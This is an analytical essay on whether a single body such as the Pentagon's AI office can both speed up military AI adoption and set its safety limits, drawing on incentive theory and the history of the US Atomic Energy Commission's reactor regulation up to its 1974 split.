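# Should the same institution both promote military AI and set its safety limits?

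## What it means for one body to promote military AI and set its limits

The US Department of Defense's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) works to get artificial intelligence into use across the armed forces. It also leads the department's policy on using AI responsibly. Governments have long faced the question of whether one body can do both jobs well, and whether outsiders should trust the limits it writes. For example, the Atomic Energy Commission both developed and regulated civilian nuclear power until Congress abolished it in 1974.

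On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, signed the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), a secondary name for the Department of Defense since September 2025. He ordered the removal of "blockers" to rapid fielding, including in data sharing, security authorisations, contracting, and test and evaluation. He expected the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) to act as a "Wartime CDAO" in removing them, and directed it to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the strategy. CDAO also leads "Responsible AI", the department's name for its approach to safety and trustworthiness, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Even the office's Responsible AI Division combines promotion with safety work. Officials told GAO that the division had the task of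 speeding adoption by building trust through testing and monitoring, while also streamlining regulatory barriers.

CDAO officials counted 378 uses of military AI across the department in February 2026. They range from office chatbots to autonomous weapons, which once switched on can select and attack targets without further human action. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to Google's Gemini in August on GenAI.mil, a portal meant for some three million civilian and military staff. Maven, begun in 2017, detects and identifies objects in images and video so that commanders can locate them. Other software recognises targets automatically. One of Hegseth's priority projects develops AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, for everything from campaign planning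 to the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it. The same rule would not suit all these uses, because a chatbot that invents a reference may waste an afternoon, while a recognition program that mistakes a farm vehicle for a missile launcher may kill a family.

### Terms and questions

A promoter is a body whose assigned task is to get a technology developed, bought or used. CDAO is one, since its website describes its chief as "accelerating adoption across every echelon". A safety limit is a rule that forbids, delays or puts conditions on a use of the technology because of the harm it could do. Many obstacles are not safety limits. For example, a purchasing form that takes six months protects nobody, and a promoter can scrap it without loss. Testing is harder to classify, because it takes time but also finds faults. Hegseth listed it among the barriers in a January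 speech, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

A body that both promotes military AI and sets its safety limits has a dual mandate. The two broad remedies are structural separation and internal independence. Structural separation gives the two jobs to different agencies, with different heads and budgets. Internal independence keeps the safety office inside the promoting organisation but protects it, for instance with its own budget, direct access to the organisation's leadership or a fixed term for its head. One form of internal protection is technical authority, the power to set engineering standards and approve departures from them, held by people who are not responsible for cost and schedule. Both remedies aim at a credible limit, which is one that outsiders have reason to expect will hold when it delays something the institution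 wants.

Formal protections alone do not determine how independent a regulator is. *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015), a review of research on how governments organise regulators, treats independence as a continuum and separates what the law provides from what happens in practice. Six questions help to place any body on that continuum, and they apply to all the cases that follow.

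1. Who appoints and removes the safety head? When President Reagan made a pro-industry lawyer general counsel of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in 1981, Carrigan and Poole recount, the commission's lawsuits fell almost at once, and they rose just as abruptly when he left.
2. Who sets the budget? Many scholars think this matters more than protection from dismissal, since whoever grants the money can withhold it.
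3. Who holds the technical knowledge? A reviewer who depends on the builder to explain the system can check only what the builder explains. Much of the knowledge comes from assurance, the work of showing by testing and review that a system does what it should, within its limits.
4. Can the body stop a system, or only advise? Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, a legal study of agencies with conflicting goals, contrasts an agency that comments on another's decisions, as a lobbyist would, with one that can block them.
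5. Who sees its findings? They may go to the promoter's own chief, to Congress or to the public.
6. Who can waive its rules? A waiver is permission to skip a requirement in a particular case, and a strict rule with easy waivers may bind nobody.

### How promotion can weaken a limit

An institution can measure its progress in adopting military AI by counting the systems fielded, the users logged in, and the days between a model's release and its arrival on military networks. Avoided accidents leave nothing to count, so after a year without accidents it is hard to tell whether the rules worked or the institution was lucky.

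The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out what this difference does to someone with several tasks. Their agent (an employee, say) divides effort among tasks on behalf of a principal (the employer), who sees only noisy signals of the results. The principal pays a fixed sum plus a commission on each signal. Call the commission on task *i* α*ᵢ*, and let μ*ᵢ*′ stand for how much a little more effort moves the signal for that task. The agent works on each task up to the point where

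α*ᵢ* μ*ᵢ*′ = C′,

where C′ is the cost to the agent of one more unit of effort of any kind. If the left side falls short of C′ even at zero effort, the agent ignores the task altogether. Since effort on every task draws on the same supply, a higher commission on speed pulls attention away from safety.

A commission on a badly measured task makes the agent's income depend on chance, so raising the commission on safety as well adds risk. If measurement errors are independent, the cost of that risk for each task is ½ *r* α*ᵢ*² σ*ᵢ*², where *r* is the agent's dislike of risk, α*ᵢ* the commission rate and σ*ᵢ*² the variance of the measurement error. The incentive therefore costs more when the task is measured less accurately. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a principal may do better to weaken the reward for the task that is easy to measure, even down to a flat wage. Their standard example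 is paying teachers by test scores, which raises scores while curiosity and writing suffer. The other remedy is to divide the work, giving the hard-to-measure tasks to one person on weak incentives and the easy ones to another on strong incentives.

Hegseth's strategy, by comparison, moves in the wrong direction for a body with a dual mandate. He told CDAO to track "deployment velocity" and cycle times for the priority projects and report on them monthly. He also told it to devise measures of usage and mission impact, which are to be the main basis for deciding which AI efforts get more resources. The public memo contains no comparable measure of harm avoided.

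Biber concedes that Congress and presidents reward agencies far more crudely than firms reward staff, but he argues that holding hearings, cutting budgets and dismissing appointees is enough to produce the distortion. It can occur without corruption or capture by industry, even when the agency sincerely shares all the goals its masters set. His main case is the US Forest Service, whose duties cover timber, wildlife, water and recreation. Supervisors judged field staff by timber quotas. Timber sales supplied a significant part of the budget, and most recruits came from a forestry profession that saw growing timber as its purpose. Congress wrote the wider list of goals into law in 1960, but the service did not give the other goals much more weight until the later 1980s and 1990s. However, members of Congress who controlled the service's money were pressing for more timber all along, so some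 of what looks like neglect of its instructions was compliance with what those members wanted.

Careers and staff tend to follow the larger task in the same way. The Pentagon office overseeing responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts in February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). This left little capacity to support the limits while the department was speeding up. Vacancies have many causes, however, so the figure alone doesn't show that promotion crowded out oversight.

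A promoter usually controls the evidence too, because it runs the tests or pays for them, picks the conditions and decides who reads the results. It can skew that evidence without falsifying anything, by putting off the hardest test until after fielding or by limiting who sees the result. Military secrecy, which often has good reasons, makes this easier than it would be with a new drug. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* says that basic information on whether these systems are effective and safe is often hidden from Congress and the public. There may also be no office responsible for producing the evidence. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 on AI and national security made assurance one of its four pillars, but a commentary in War on the Rocks pointed out that the memorandum named no office to do the work and directed no money to it.

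Statistics on US agencies moderately support the theory. Carrigan and Poole report that regulators which also run non-regulatory programmes meet their goals less often, on average, than agencies that mainly regulate and agencies with no important regulatory mission. Staff surveys suggest one reason is that employees in the mixed agencies are less sure how their work relates to the agency's priorities. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (Carrigan, 2018) likewise finds that agencies balancing more programmes perform worse. However, these averages cover agencies as different as the tax service and the wildlife service, and they measure how well agencies meet their goals in general, not how strict their safety rules are. The review also finds that a visible conflict of goals can damage an agency's credibility even where the conflict caused none of its failures.

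### The case for keeping both jobs together

People who build a system are usually the first to find its faults. They know which data were thin and which demonstration took three attempts. If a different agency handles safety, it has to get that knowledge from the builders, perhaps through a document edited to make the system look better. Ben Bernanke, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, made this argument to Congress in 2010, when critics wanted the central bank to give up supervising commercial banks. He said its supervisory and central banking roles improved each other. He was defending his own institution's powers, but Carrigan and Poole accept that combined agencies can share information more easily, and that separate ones duplicate work and fight over jurisdiction.

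A promoter also has a reason to want limits. "Safety is critical because unsafe systems are ineffective systems," Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks said when she launched the Pentagon's 2023 AI adoption strategy, in remarks published by Joint Base San Antonio.

Defense One's *Military AI needs guardrails* (2025) likewise argues that the armed forces will want guardrails in their models for their own protection, even after removing those that make no sense for a military, such as discouraging users from killing people. The Pentagon has similarly reasoned in its official position since 2022 that soldiers hesitate to use what they do not trust, so testing that earns their trust speeds adoption.

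This is a claim that safety and speed are what economists call complements, tasks that make each other easier. An agency tends to do complementary tasks better when it handles both, so if the claim holds throughout, there is little case for separating them. But it seems to hold only for some harms, because an institution's self-interest protects reliability fairly well and outsiders much less. A drone that crashes on launch hurts the unit flying it, and the unit will complain. A recognition program that marks too many people as combatants may look effective to its operators while harming civilians who have no say in procurement.

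A regulator with only a safety mission would also have blind spots, because the harm from a bad approval is much easier to see than the harm from a late one. Biber notes that Congress charges the US drug regulator with both safety and prompt access. A body with only the first duty would have little reason to consider the harm caused by delay. In war that harm can include deaths, as when a defence system identifies incoming missiles too slowly. Hegseth made a strong version of this argument when he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being the match between what an AI system does and what its operators intend. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* found the same judgement in a strategy covering warships and Marine Corps units. That judgement may well be right for missile defence,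 but it is hard to see how it could be right for all 378 uses, and the public memo includes no estimate of either risk.

Some work cannot sensibly be divided. Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that keeping up quality and producing output are not always separable, and Biber thinks it would be silly to put logging, mining and grazing on the same land under three agencies. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan 2017) goes further and disputes the common view that competing missions explain the regulatory failures behind the financial crisis, the Gulf of Mexico oil spill and the Fukushima nuclear disaster.

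Governments also have options short of a split. Congress can take back the power to make a decision, as it did in 1964 with the designation of wilderness areas. It can give a second agency a veto over particular decisions. It can also force an agency to hire people with different training, which was one effect of the 1970 law requiring environmental impact statements. Biber finds that some agencies changed under that law, while others put their new specialists in units with little influence over what got built.

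### What an approval is worth

An invented example shows why the choice of reviewer matters. Suppose 1,000 AI systems come up for review and 800 are safe. A strict reviewer passes 98% of the safe systems and 20% of the unsafe ones. A lenient reviewer passes 99% of the safe systems and 80% of the unsafe ones.

| | Safe systems approved | Unsafe systems approved | Chance that an approved system is safe |
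|---|---|---|---|
| Strict reviewer | 784 | 40 | 784 / 824, about 95% |
| Lenient reviewer | 792 | 160 | 792 / 952, about 83% |

Before any review, an outsider could be 80% confident that a system picked at random is safe. The lenient reviewer's approval raises that confidence by about three percentage points, and the strict reviewer's by about fifteen. The strict reviewer stops 160 unsafe systems instead of 40, but also holds back 16 safe ones instead of 8. Whether the stricter review is better overall depends on how much harm is done by delaying safe systems and by approving unsafe ones, and the argument about speed bears on the first of these.

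Suppose the outsider cannot tell which reviewer approved a system and thinks each equally likely. Confidence in the system is then about 89%. A strict reviewer inside a promoting agency may therefore do excellent work and still have its approvals trusted less than they deserve. This also hurts the promoter if commanders hesitate to use approved systems. Independence can remove that doubt if the reviewer remains competent. An independent reviewer who cannot tell good systems from bad, and passes 80% of each, leaves confidence at 80%. To tell these reviewers apart, an outsider would need to see which systems they rejected and what later went wrong with those they passed.

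## How the Atomic Energy Commission handled reactor safety, 1954 to 1973

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to run a government monopoly on nuclear technology, mainly for weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the technology to private companies and gave the Commission three tasks: continuing its weapons work, promoting commercial nuclear power, and protecting the public from its hazards. Walker and Wellock (2010) conclude in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* that one agency could not combine these tasks. In their view, the Commission put its military and promotional duties first, and as a result the public gradually stopped trusting it on safety.

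Forecasts from the early 1950s showed no immediate need for nuclear electricity, but officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would develop it first. In 1953 Commissioner Thomas Murray spoke of a "nuclear power race" and warned that countries short of energy would move towards the Soviet Union if it won. American power companies were less eager, because nuclear plants would cost much more than coal plants and quick profits were unlikely. In January 1955 the Commission tried to attract them by offering research in its own laboratories, subsidies for industry's research and seven years' free use of government-owned fuel.

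Congress wanted to go faster still. Eighteen senators and representatives oversaw the Commission through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, and the committee's Democratic majority wanted the government to build reactors itself. A 1956 bill to make the Commission build six reactors narrowly failed. The Commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, preferred to have private industry build them and needed to show that companies were already doing so.

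Safety rules could slow those companies down. Commissioner Willard Libby worried in 1955 that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". Many officials agreed, but they also knew that one bad accident could destroy the industry. They had difficulty telling which rules were necessary because engineers had little experience of how steel held up inside a reactor or how uranium reacted with water.

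The Commission therefore judged each application individually, in two steps. It first granted a construction permit if it had "reasonable assurance" that the company could build and run the plant at the chosen site without undue risk to the public. The company could leave unsolved problems until the second step, when it applied for an operating licence. The Commission's regulatory staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts, reviewed each application and advised the commissioners, who made the decision.

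### The reactor near Detroit

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison, applied for a permit to build a fast breeder reactor at Lagoona Beach on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. A breeder makes more nuclear fuel than it uses. This one would use liquid sodium as its coolant, and engineers knew much less about the design than about light-water reactors, which use ordinary water.

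The Commission's small test breeder in Idaho had just had an accident. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) describes an experiment there on 29 November 1955 that melted part of the core within two seconds. The scientists knew that a meltdown was possible and had taken precautions, but after a misunderstanding the operator used the slower of two ways to shut the reactor down. The chain reaction in a stable reactor slows as the core heats up, but in the test breeder the fuel rods bent as they heated, and the reaction sped up.

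The advisers needed to know whether the Detroit reactor could do the same, and whether a meltdown could break the containment, the sealed structure that keeps radioactive material in. In March 1956 a company physicist described three possible accidents to some of the advisers. He estimated that one would release energy equal to about five tons of TNT, but he had not yet calculated the energy of the other two.

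On 6 June the Advisory Committee wrote that there was "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that the reactor could run at the site without danger to the public. Its members had seen nothing that showed the reactor was unsafe, but they asked for experiments on the core's response to heat and on the strength of the containment. They also wanted faster work on a larger test breeder, which the Commission did not expect to run before 1959.

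Members disagreed about how far the experiments would settle the matter. Harvey Brooks, the Harvard professor who led the committee's work on fast reactors, estimated that he was about 95% confident and that some colleagues' confidence was as low as 50%. He worried most about the lack of a prototype. He wrote that new technology always produced surprises, many of them from "matters of apparently trivial detail".

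Congress learned about the case from budget hearings at the end of June. Clarence Cannon, who chaired the House Appropriations Committee, told Strauss that the company did not intend to build its reactor any time soon. Strauss replied that the company had already spent $8 million and would break ground on 8 August. "I have been invited to attend the ceremony; I intend to do so," he said, although the Commission had not yet decided whether to grant the permit. The next day Murray, who wanted more money for research, read the advisers' conclusions into the record. He also took them to Senator Clinton Anderson, chairman of the Joint Committee, who later wrote that Murray believed the Commission meant to ignore the danger and grant the permit.

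The law required the Commission to keep the Joint Committee "fully and currently informed". But when Anderson asked for the report, the Commission sent it with a request to keep it confidential, and he returned it. The Commission refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy. It argued that advisers would be less independent and less useful if outsiders could read their advice while a decision was pending. This was a reasonable worry, but Harold Price, who ran the regulatory staff, had given the applicant a copy in mid-June, so the company could read and answer the criticism while people living near the site could not. The Commission released the report in October, after the commissioners learned what Price had done, and admitted that its request for confidentiality had been a mistake.

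Price's staff recommended granting the permit. The company had agreed in July to carry out many of the experiments, and the staff thought the company could solve the remaining problems before it needed an operating licence. The staff did no research of its own and relied on the advisers, the company and the Commission's reactor development division for most of its information.

At the start of August, the commissioners voted three to one for the permit. The fifth commissioner, the mathematician John von Neumann, was ill. Murray voted against it after the Advisory Committee's chairman, Rogers McCullough, told him that the committee's views had not changed. Explaining the majority's reasoning, Harold Vance said the Commission would not ordinarily issue a permit before a company had met reasonable safety requirements, but waiting for assurance "might delay a very important program". He said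 the chances of solving the safety problems were very good. At his urging, the Commission called the permit "conditional" to stress that the reactor could not run until the company had solved them. Murray asked that the press release mention the divided vote, but the others refused.

Vance had a case, since a reactor under construction cannot release radiation and McCullough told his committee a week later that he did not think the Commission had gone against its advice. But money spent on construction makes it harder to refuse an operating licence later. Three trade unions with many members around Detroit and Toledo challenged the permit, and the Commission held a hearing in 1957. Price had warned the Commission's consultants that appearing for the unions might break conflict-of-interest laws, and no nuclear expert volunteered to testify for them. The Commission upheld its own decision,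 and the company kept building while the case went through the courts. An appeals court ruled for the unions, but in June 1961 the Supreme Court ruled for the Commission. The majority accepted that a definitive safety finding could wait for the operating licence. Justice William Douglas dissented, writing that "when millions have been invested, the momentum is on the side of the applicant".

The company named the reactor after the physicist Enrico Fermi and first ran it in 1963. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of sodium to part of the core, and some of the fuel melted. The containment held and nobody was hurt. The company restarted the reactor in 1970 and closed it for good in 1972. The cause of the accident was closer to the trivial detail Brooks had worried about than to the runaway reaction in Idaho. Vance was right that the company could get the reactor to work,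 but a prototype at a remote site might have revealed the fault without putting Detroit at risk.

### Reforms that kept safety inside the Commission

After the vote Anderson said he would ask Congress to consider splitting the Commission into one agency for promotion and another for regulation. The Joint Committee's staff studied the idea and advised against it for the time being, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. Price and the Commission's general counsel, William Mitchell, had made the same argument at greater length. They wrote that good scientists wanted to belong to a recognised technical team, and that regulators in a separate agency would lose daily contact with the laboratories. They also thought a single body should weigh safety against the growth of the industry.

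Price and Mitchell were defending their own organisation, but the regulators did depend on the rest of the Commission. Even in 1960 the two branches that reviewed reactor designs had only fifteen engineers and physicists between them, and they borrowed specialists in subjects such as earthquakes and weather from elsewhere in the Commission. David Toll, the lawyer who wrote the congressional study, expected the arguments against a split to weaken once nuclear power became commercial.

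Anderson instead tried to strengthen safety review inside the Commission. He proposed to write the Advisory Committee into law, make it report publicly on every power reactor, and require a public hearing on every application. The Commission opposed all three changes, but it badly wanted a bill that would have the government insure reactor owners against the cost of a major accident. Anderson attached his changes to that bill, and the Commission accepted them to get the insurance.

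The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 provided $500 million of government cover for each reactor, on top of the $60 million at most that private insurers offered. General Electric had told Congress that without such a law it would stop work on a plant it was building in Illinois. In a study for the Commission, Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that the worst accident it considered might kill up to 3,400 people and cause about $7 billion of damage. The few experts willing to guess put the yearly chance of a major release from one reactor between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, a range so wide that it gave the people setting safety limits very little guidance.

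Representative Chet Holifield, another member of the Joint Committee, went further and proposed forbidding the Commission to license a reactor if the advisers reported against it. He said this would give them "some teeth". The House rejected his amendment overwhelmingly. The advisers now had to publish their findings, but the Commission could still license a reactor they opposed.

Outsiders learned less from publication and hearings than Anderson had hoped. The advisers' public reports were short letters that had to reconcile the views of ten to fifteen experts, and Mazuzan and Walker call them rather bland. The Commission had predicted that publication would make advice less candid, and the letters partly support that prediction. The hearings added little because the staff and the company had usually settled their differences in private beforehand. Apart from the Detroit case, no member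 of the public contested a reactor application before the summer of 1962. The lawyers who presided had no training in reactor engineering and could not consult the staff off the record. In 1962 Congress allowed boards that included technical experts to preside instead. It also let the Commission skip the second hearing, held before a reactor started up, if nobody asked for one.

The Commission also changed its own organisation. Until the end of 1957, Price's division handled some promotional work as well as regulation. The Commission then gave regulation its own division, but Price still reported to the general manager, who ran the agency day to day. Commissioner Loren Olson objected to this arrangement early in 1961. He argued that regulators should not work under senior staff who had promotional duties, and that a general manager with thirteen officers reporting to him had too little time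 for safety. The general manager, A. R. Luedecke, thought it was too early to change the arrangement and expected a change to duplicate staff and create red tape. The commissioners sided with Olson, partly because they feared that Congress would otherwise impose something worse. In March 1961 they made Price director of regulation, reporting directly to them.

Two former Commission lawyers, William Berman and Lee Hydeman, recommended a complete split that same month. President Kennedy disagreed, telling a press conference that there was a "fair balance today" between development and regulation. Congress did not separate the two until the Energy Reorganization Act of October 1974. Wellock and Boyle's *Atomic Fission* (2025) recounts the act's passage.

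### More reactors and bigger ones

The director of regulation took the post when reactors were few and small. Utilities then ordered 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967, as manufacturers sold plants at a loss to win the market and coal plants were criticized for polluting the air. Walker and Wellock report that between 1965 and 1970 the regulatory staff grew by about 50% while its licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600%. Each staff member therefore had nearly five times as much work. The average time to process a construction permit rose from about a year to more than eighteen months. Utilities complained bitterly, and one executive called the process "a modern day Spanish Inquisition".

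The new reactors were also harder to judge. In the late 1960s companies were designing plants of 800 to 1,100 megawatts, but operating experience extended only to plants of about 200 megawatts. The companies also wanted to build nearer to cities, which meant relying less on distance and more on safety equipment.

Size mattered because a reactor core keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, and a larger core produces more. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, this heat can melt the fuel unless an emergency system quickly pumps in more water. Experts were confident that a small reactor's containment would hold even if the fuel melted, but manufacturers had not enlarged their containment buildings in proportion to the cores. The Advisory Committee warned of the danger, and in 1966 the Commission set up a task force under William Ergen, a reactor safety expert from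 Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The task force reported in October 1967 that a meltdown was improbable but could breach the containment if emergency cooling failed, so the public's protection now depended heavily on that cooling.

Hardly anyone had tested what happened when a reactor's coolant escaped. The Commission had planned since the early 1960s to build a reactor in Idaho for this purpose, the Loss-of-Fluid Test reactor, but weak management, a design change and reduced funding repeatedly delayed it. The Commission also took money from this and other safety research on light-water reactors, which utilities were already building near towns, to develop breeder reactors that it hoped they would build later. Its chairman from 1961 to 1971, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, called the breeder "a priority national goal" because it promised an almost unlimited supply of energy. The advisers and the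 regulatory staff complained about the transfer but could not prevent it.

### The emergency cooling tests

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran small preliminary experiments to help design the delayed test reactor. They used a model core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, and heated it with electricity instead of nuclear fuel. They let the cooling water escape, as it would through a broken pipe, and then injected emergency coolant. The escaping water had created high steam pressure inside the vessel, which kept the emergency coolant away from the core. About 90% of that coolant flowed out through the same break.

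The model was a poor copy of a power reactor. It was much smaller, with a different design and different coolant channels. Water that missed a nine-inch core might well reach a twelve-foot one, so the result did not show that emergency cooling would fail in a real plant. But the result surprised the researchers, which cast doubt on the methods engineers used to predict what would happen in a real accident. The case for emergency cooling rested largely on those predictions because there was no full-scale test to rely on.

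The news came at a bad time for the Commission. Utilities facing power shortages and the Joint Committee both wanted faster licensing. Opponents were contesting several new plants, and Seaborg was asking President Nixon to support the breeder. The Commission tried to keep the results from the public and withheld information about them even from the Joint Committee, which it was legally required to keep informed. But Price told a task force to produce a paper on emergency cooling within a month, and Seaborg asked the White House budget office for more money for light-water safety research for the first time.

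In June 1971, before the task force had finished, the commissioners published interim criteria that every plant's emergency cooling had to meet. The criteria in effect limited how much heat a reactor could generate, so some utilities would have to run their plants at lower power, which would cost them money. Price told reporters that nobody could guarantee absolute safety but that he was confident the cooling systems would work.

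News of the tests came out anyway, and even friendly observers complained about how the Commission had handled them. Critics called for licensing to stop and for the eleven plants then running to close. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded in 1969 to protest the misuse of technology, called the interim criteria "operationally vague and meaningless". Scientists in the Commission's own laboratories shared some of these doubts but avoided such language.

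The Commission hoped to settle the matter for all plants at once instead of arguing about it at every licence hearing. In early 1972 it opened a general hearing that took up 135 days over a year and a half and filled more than 22,000 pages. The testimony revealed that the Commission's own experts disagreed about the value of the interim criteria, and front-page reports damaged its reputation further. The final rule made changes that Walker and Wellock call small but important. One lowered the temperature limit for the metal casing around the fuel in a calculated accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit.

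The hearings improved the rule and exposed a disagreement that outsiders could not otherwise have seen. The Commission could have begun them before publishing the interim criteria and explained the tests' limits when it announced the results. Its critics would still have used the tests against it but could not have accused it of hiding them.

### How seriously the staff took safety

Walker and Wellock defend much of the regulatory staff's work. The staff based its early rules on the best science available and allowed for wide uncertainty by assuming bad conditions when it calculated the effects of an accident. It required backup equipment and imposed demands that the industry fought. The Commission never promised that accidents were impossible. Clifford Beck, Price's deputy, told the Joint Committee in 1967 that nobody could be fully certain that a reactor would not release radioactive material.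 The staff also took the failed cooling tests seriously, although it did not think they showed a basic flaw in existing designs.

The historians worked for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which inherited this staff in 1975, so they probably had some sympathy for it. However, they had free access to the records and they criticise the old Commission sharply. Their evidence also makes the defence plausible, because a staff that cared only about promotion would not have intensified reviews that utilities hated, or supported limits that forced plants to run at lower power.

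Reviewers and commissioners who took safety seriously could still make the optimistic choice when the evidence was thin. In the Detroit case, both the staff and the commissioners expected research to solve the problems in time. Walker and Wellock explain that officials found it easier to assume that safety questions would resolve themselves than to assume that companies would build reactors. A new plant was visible progress, while an unanswered safety question was a matter of judgement. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this imbalance when one task is much easier to measure than another.

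The defence also supports the staff's reputation more than the Commission's credibility. An outsider in 1971 could see that the Commission had held back the cooling tests, but could not easily see how strict its reviewers were. The staff's good work therefore did little to reassure people who had reason to doubt what the Commission told them.

### Who held the power over safety

The reforms of 1957 and 1961 changed some of the answers to the six questions but left the main powers with the commissioners.

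| Question | The Detroit case, 1956 | The cooling tests, 1970 to 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the safety head? | The Commission; he reported to the general manager, who also oversaw promotion | The Commission; he reported directly to the commissioners |
| Who sets the budget? | The Commission, with money from Congress | The same |
| Who holds the technical knowledge? | Mostly the company, the advisers and the Commission's development side | A larger regulatory staff, but the laboratories still served the whole Commission |
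| Can the body stop a reactor, or only advise? | Staff and advisers advised; the commissioners decided | Licensing boards could decide, but the commissioners could review their rulings |
| Who sees its findings? | The Commission and the company, until October | The public saw the advisers' reports on reactors; the Commission could hold back test results |
| Who can waive its rules? | The commissioners | The commissioners |

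The 1957 Act required the Commission to publish its advisers' reports on particular reactors, but not the results of research. The Commission could therefore try to keep quiet about an experiment that raised doubts about light-water plants in general.

Moving the director of regulation out from under the general manager removed one layer of management that also promoted nuclear power, but it did not give him money. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) notes that the Commission devoted most of its attention and resources to weapons and to promoting nuclear power. In 1969 it had about 7,200 employees, while the contractors who ran its laboratories had about 125,000. To get better evidence on emergency cooling, the regulators needed research money from commissioners who were also trying to build a breeder reactor. A protected safety budget would have helped the regulators more than a shorter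 reporting line.

Outsiders could do little to correct a bad decision. Archibald Cox, the solicitor general, who represented the government before the Supreme Court, told Anderson in the Detroit case that judges had no power to second-guess the Commission on safety, so it could make mistakes "which no one else can correct". Congress could have overruled the Commission by passing a law, but on nuclear matters it usually followed the Joint Committee, which wanted the breeder as much as the Commission did.

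## Why Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission and what the split changed

By 1973 even Manning Muntzing, the director of regulation at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), wanted Congress to end the agency's dual mandate. He told Congress that almost everyone who had studied the problem favoured a separate nuclear regulator "at an appropriate time". Ponangi and Lutz (2025) recount in *U.S. Federal Oversight of Nuclear Reactors by NRC, DOE, and DoD* that he thought the time had come. In the 1950s congressional staff had doubted that a small regulatory agency could recruit enough experts. By 1974 the AEC's regulatory division employed 1,400 people, and utilities had built, ordered or announced 247 nuclear plants.

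Opponents of the dual mandate had also gone to court. In January 1972 six environmental organisations asked a federal judge to split the AEC, arguing that people who contested a reactor could not get a fair hearing from an agency required to promote reactors. Judges were reluctant to go that far, according to the law review note *The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (Gross, 1976). One appeals court accepted that a conflict was possible but saw no sign that it had affected the decision in dispute. The six organisations' case ended in 1975, when the judge ruled that Congress had already settled the matter.

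### Energy research and the conflict of interest

The Senate Committee on Government Operations (1974) gave two main aims for the bill in its report *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*. The first was to bring the government's scattered energy research into one agency, the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), so that the country could meet its own energy needs as early as 1984. The second was to strengthen nuclear regulation and separate it from promotion, in response to "growing criticism that there is a basic conflict" between the two jobs.

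Congress acted when it did largely because the country needed energy. President Nixon's first reorganisation plan, in 1971, would have moved the AEC's research policy and funding to a new department but kept its dual mandate and otherwise left the agency unchanged. In June 1973 he proposed merging the AEC's laboratories and research staff into an Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), with licensing in a separate commission. Arab producers stopped selling oil to the United States that October. On 7 November Nixon asked Congress on television to pass the ERDA plan ahead of his wider reorganisation, because the country urgently needed to become self-sufficient in energy. Walker and Wellock write that he also wanted an agency that could concentrate on licensing nuclear plants and presumably do it faster.

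Criticism of the AEC influenced what Congress created more than the plan to pool energy research did. Congress could have pooled the research without creating an independent regulator, by moving licensing into the new energy agency along with everything else. But most of the money and much of the public argument concerned energy. The committee expected ERDA to have about $4.2 billion in fiscal 1975 and the new regulator about $125 million.

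The two aims also attracted different supporters. In a 1984 history quoted by the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, James Everett Katz described four interested groups. Opponents of nuclear power wanted a separate safety agency. Backers of coal, solar and oil wanted more of the research money, about 61% of which had gone to nuclear fission in fiscal 1973. The nuclear industry's allies wanted to keep developing reactors, and a fourth group wanted better overall planning of energy research. The committee's unanimous vote for the bill therefore does not show that all its members thought the AEC had been lax about safety.

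### What the budget figures show

In fiscal 1969, $9 million of the AEC's $239 million budget for developing and regulating civilian reactors, or 3.8%, went to regulation. By fiscal 1974, regulation's share had risen to 14%, or $54 million of $386 million. The senators still called the regulatory division "weak and undernourished" compared with the development side. The regulatory division had 1,400 of the AEC's 7,439 staff and one laboratory worth $1.7 million, while all the agency's technical facilities were worth $9.7 billion.

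By these figures, the regulators were the smaller part of the agency but were growing quickly before the split. Their budget rose sixfold in five years, while the development budget rose by less than half. The number of plants built, ordered or announced grew from 104 to 247 over the same period, but regulatory funding per plant still rose from about $87,000 to about $219,000, before allowing for inflation. Most of the increase came between 1970 and 1973, when the AEC was defending its emergency cooling rules and, after losing a court case in 1971, had to examine the environmental effects of new plants much more thoroughly. Outside pressure probably increased the regulators' budget while they were still part of the agency that promoted nuclear power.

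The percentages do not show whether the regulator had enough money. Building experimental reactors costs far more than reviewing designs, so even a well-funded regulator might receive a small share. The staff comparison is also flawed, because the total of 7,439 includes people who worked on weapons but leaves out about 85,000 contractors in the laboratories and factories.

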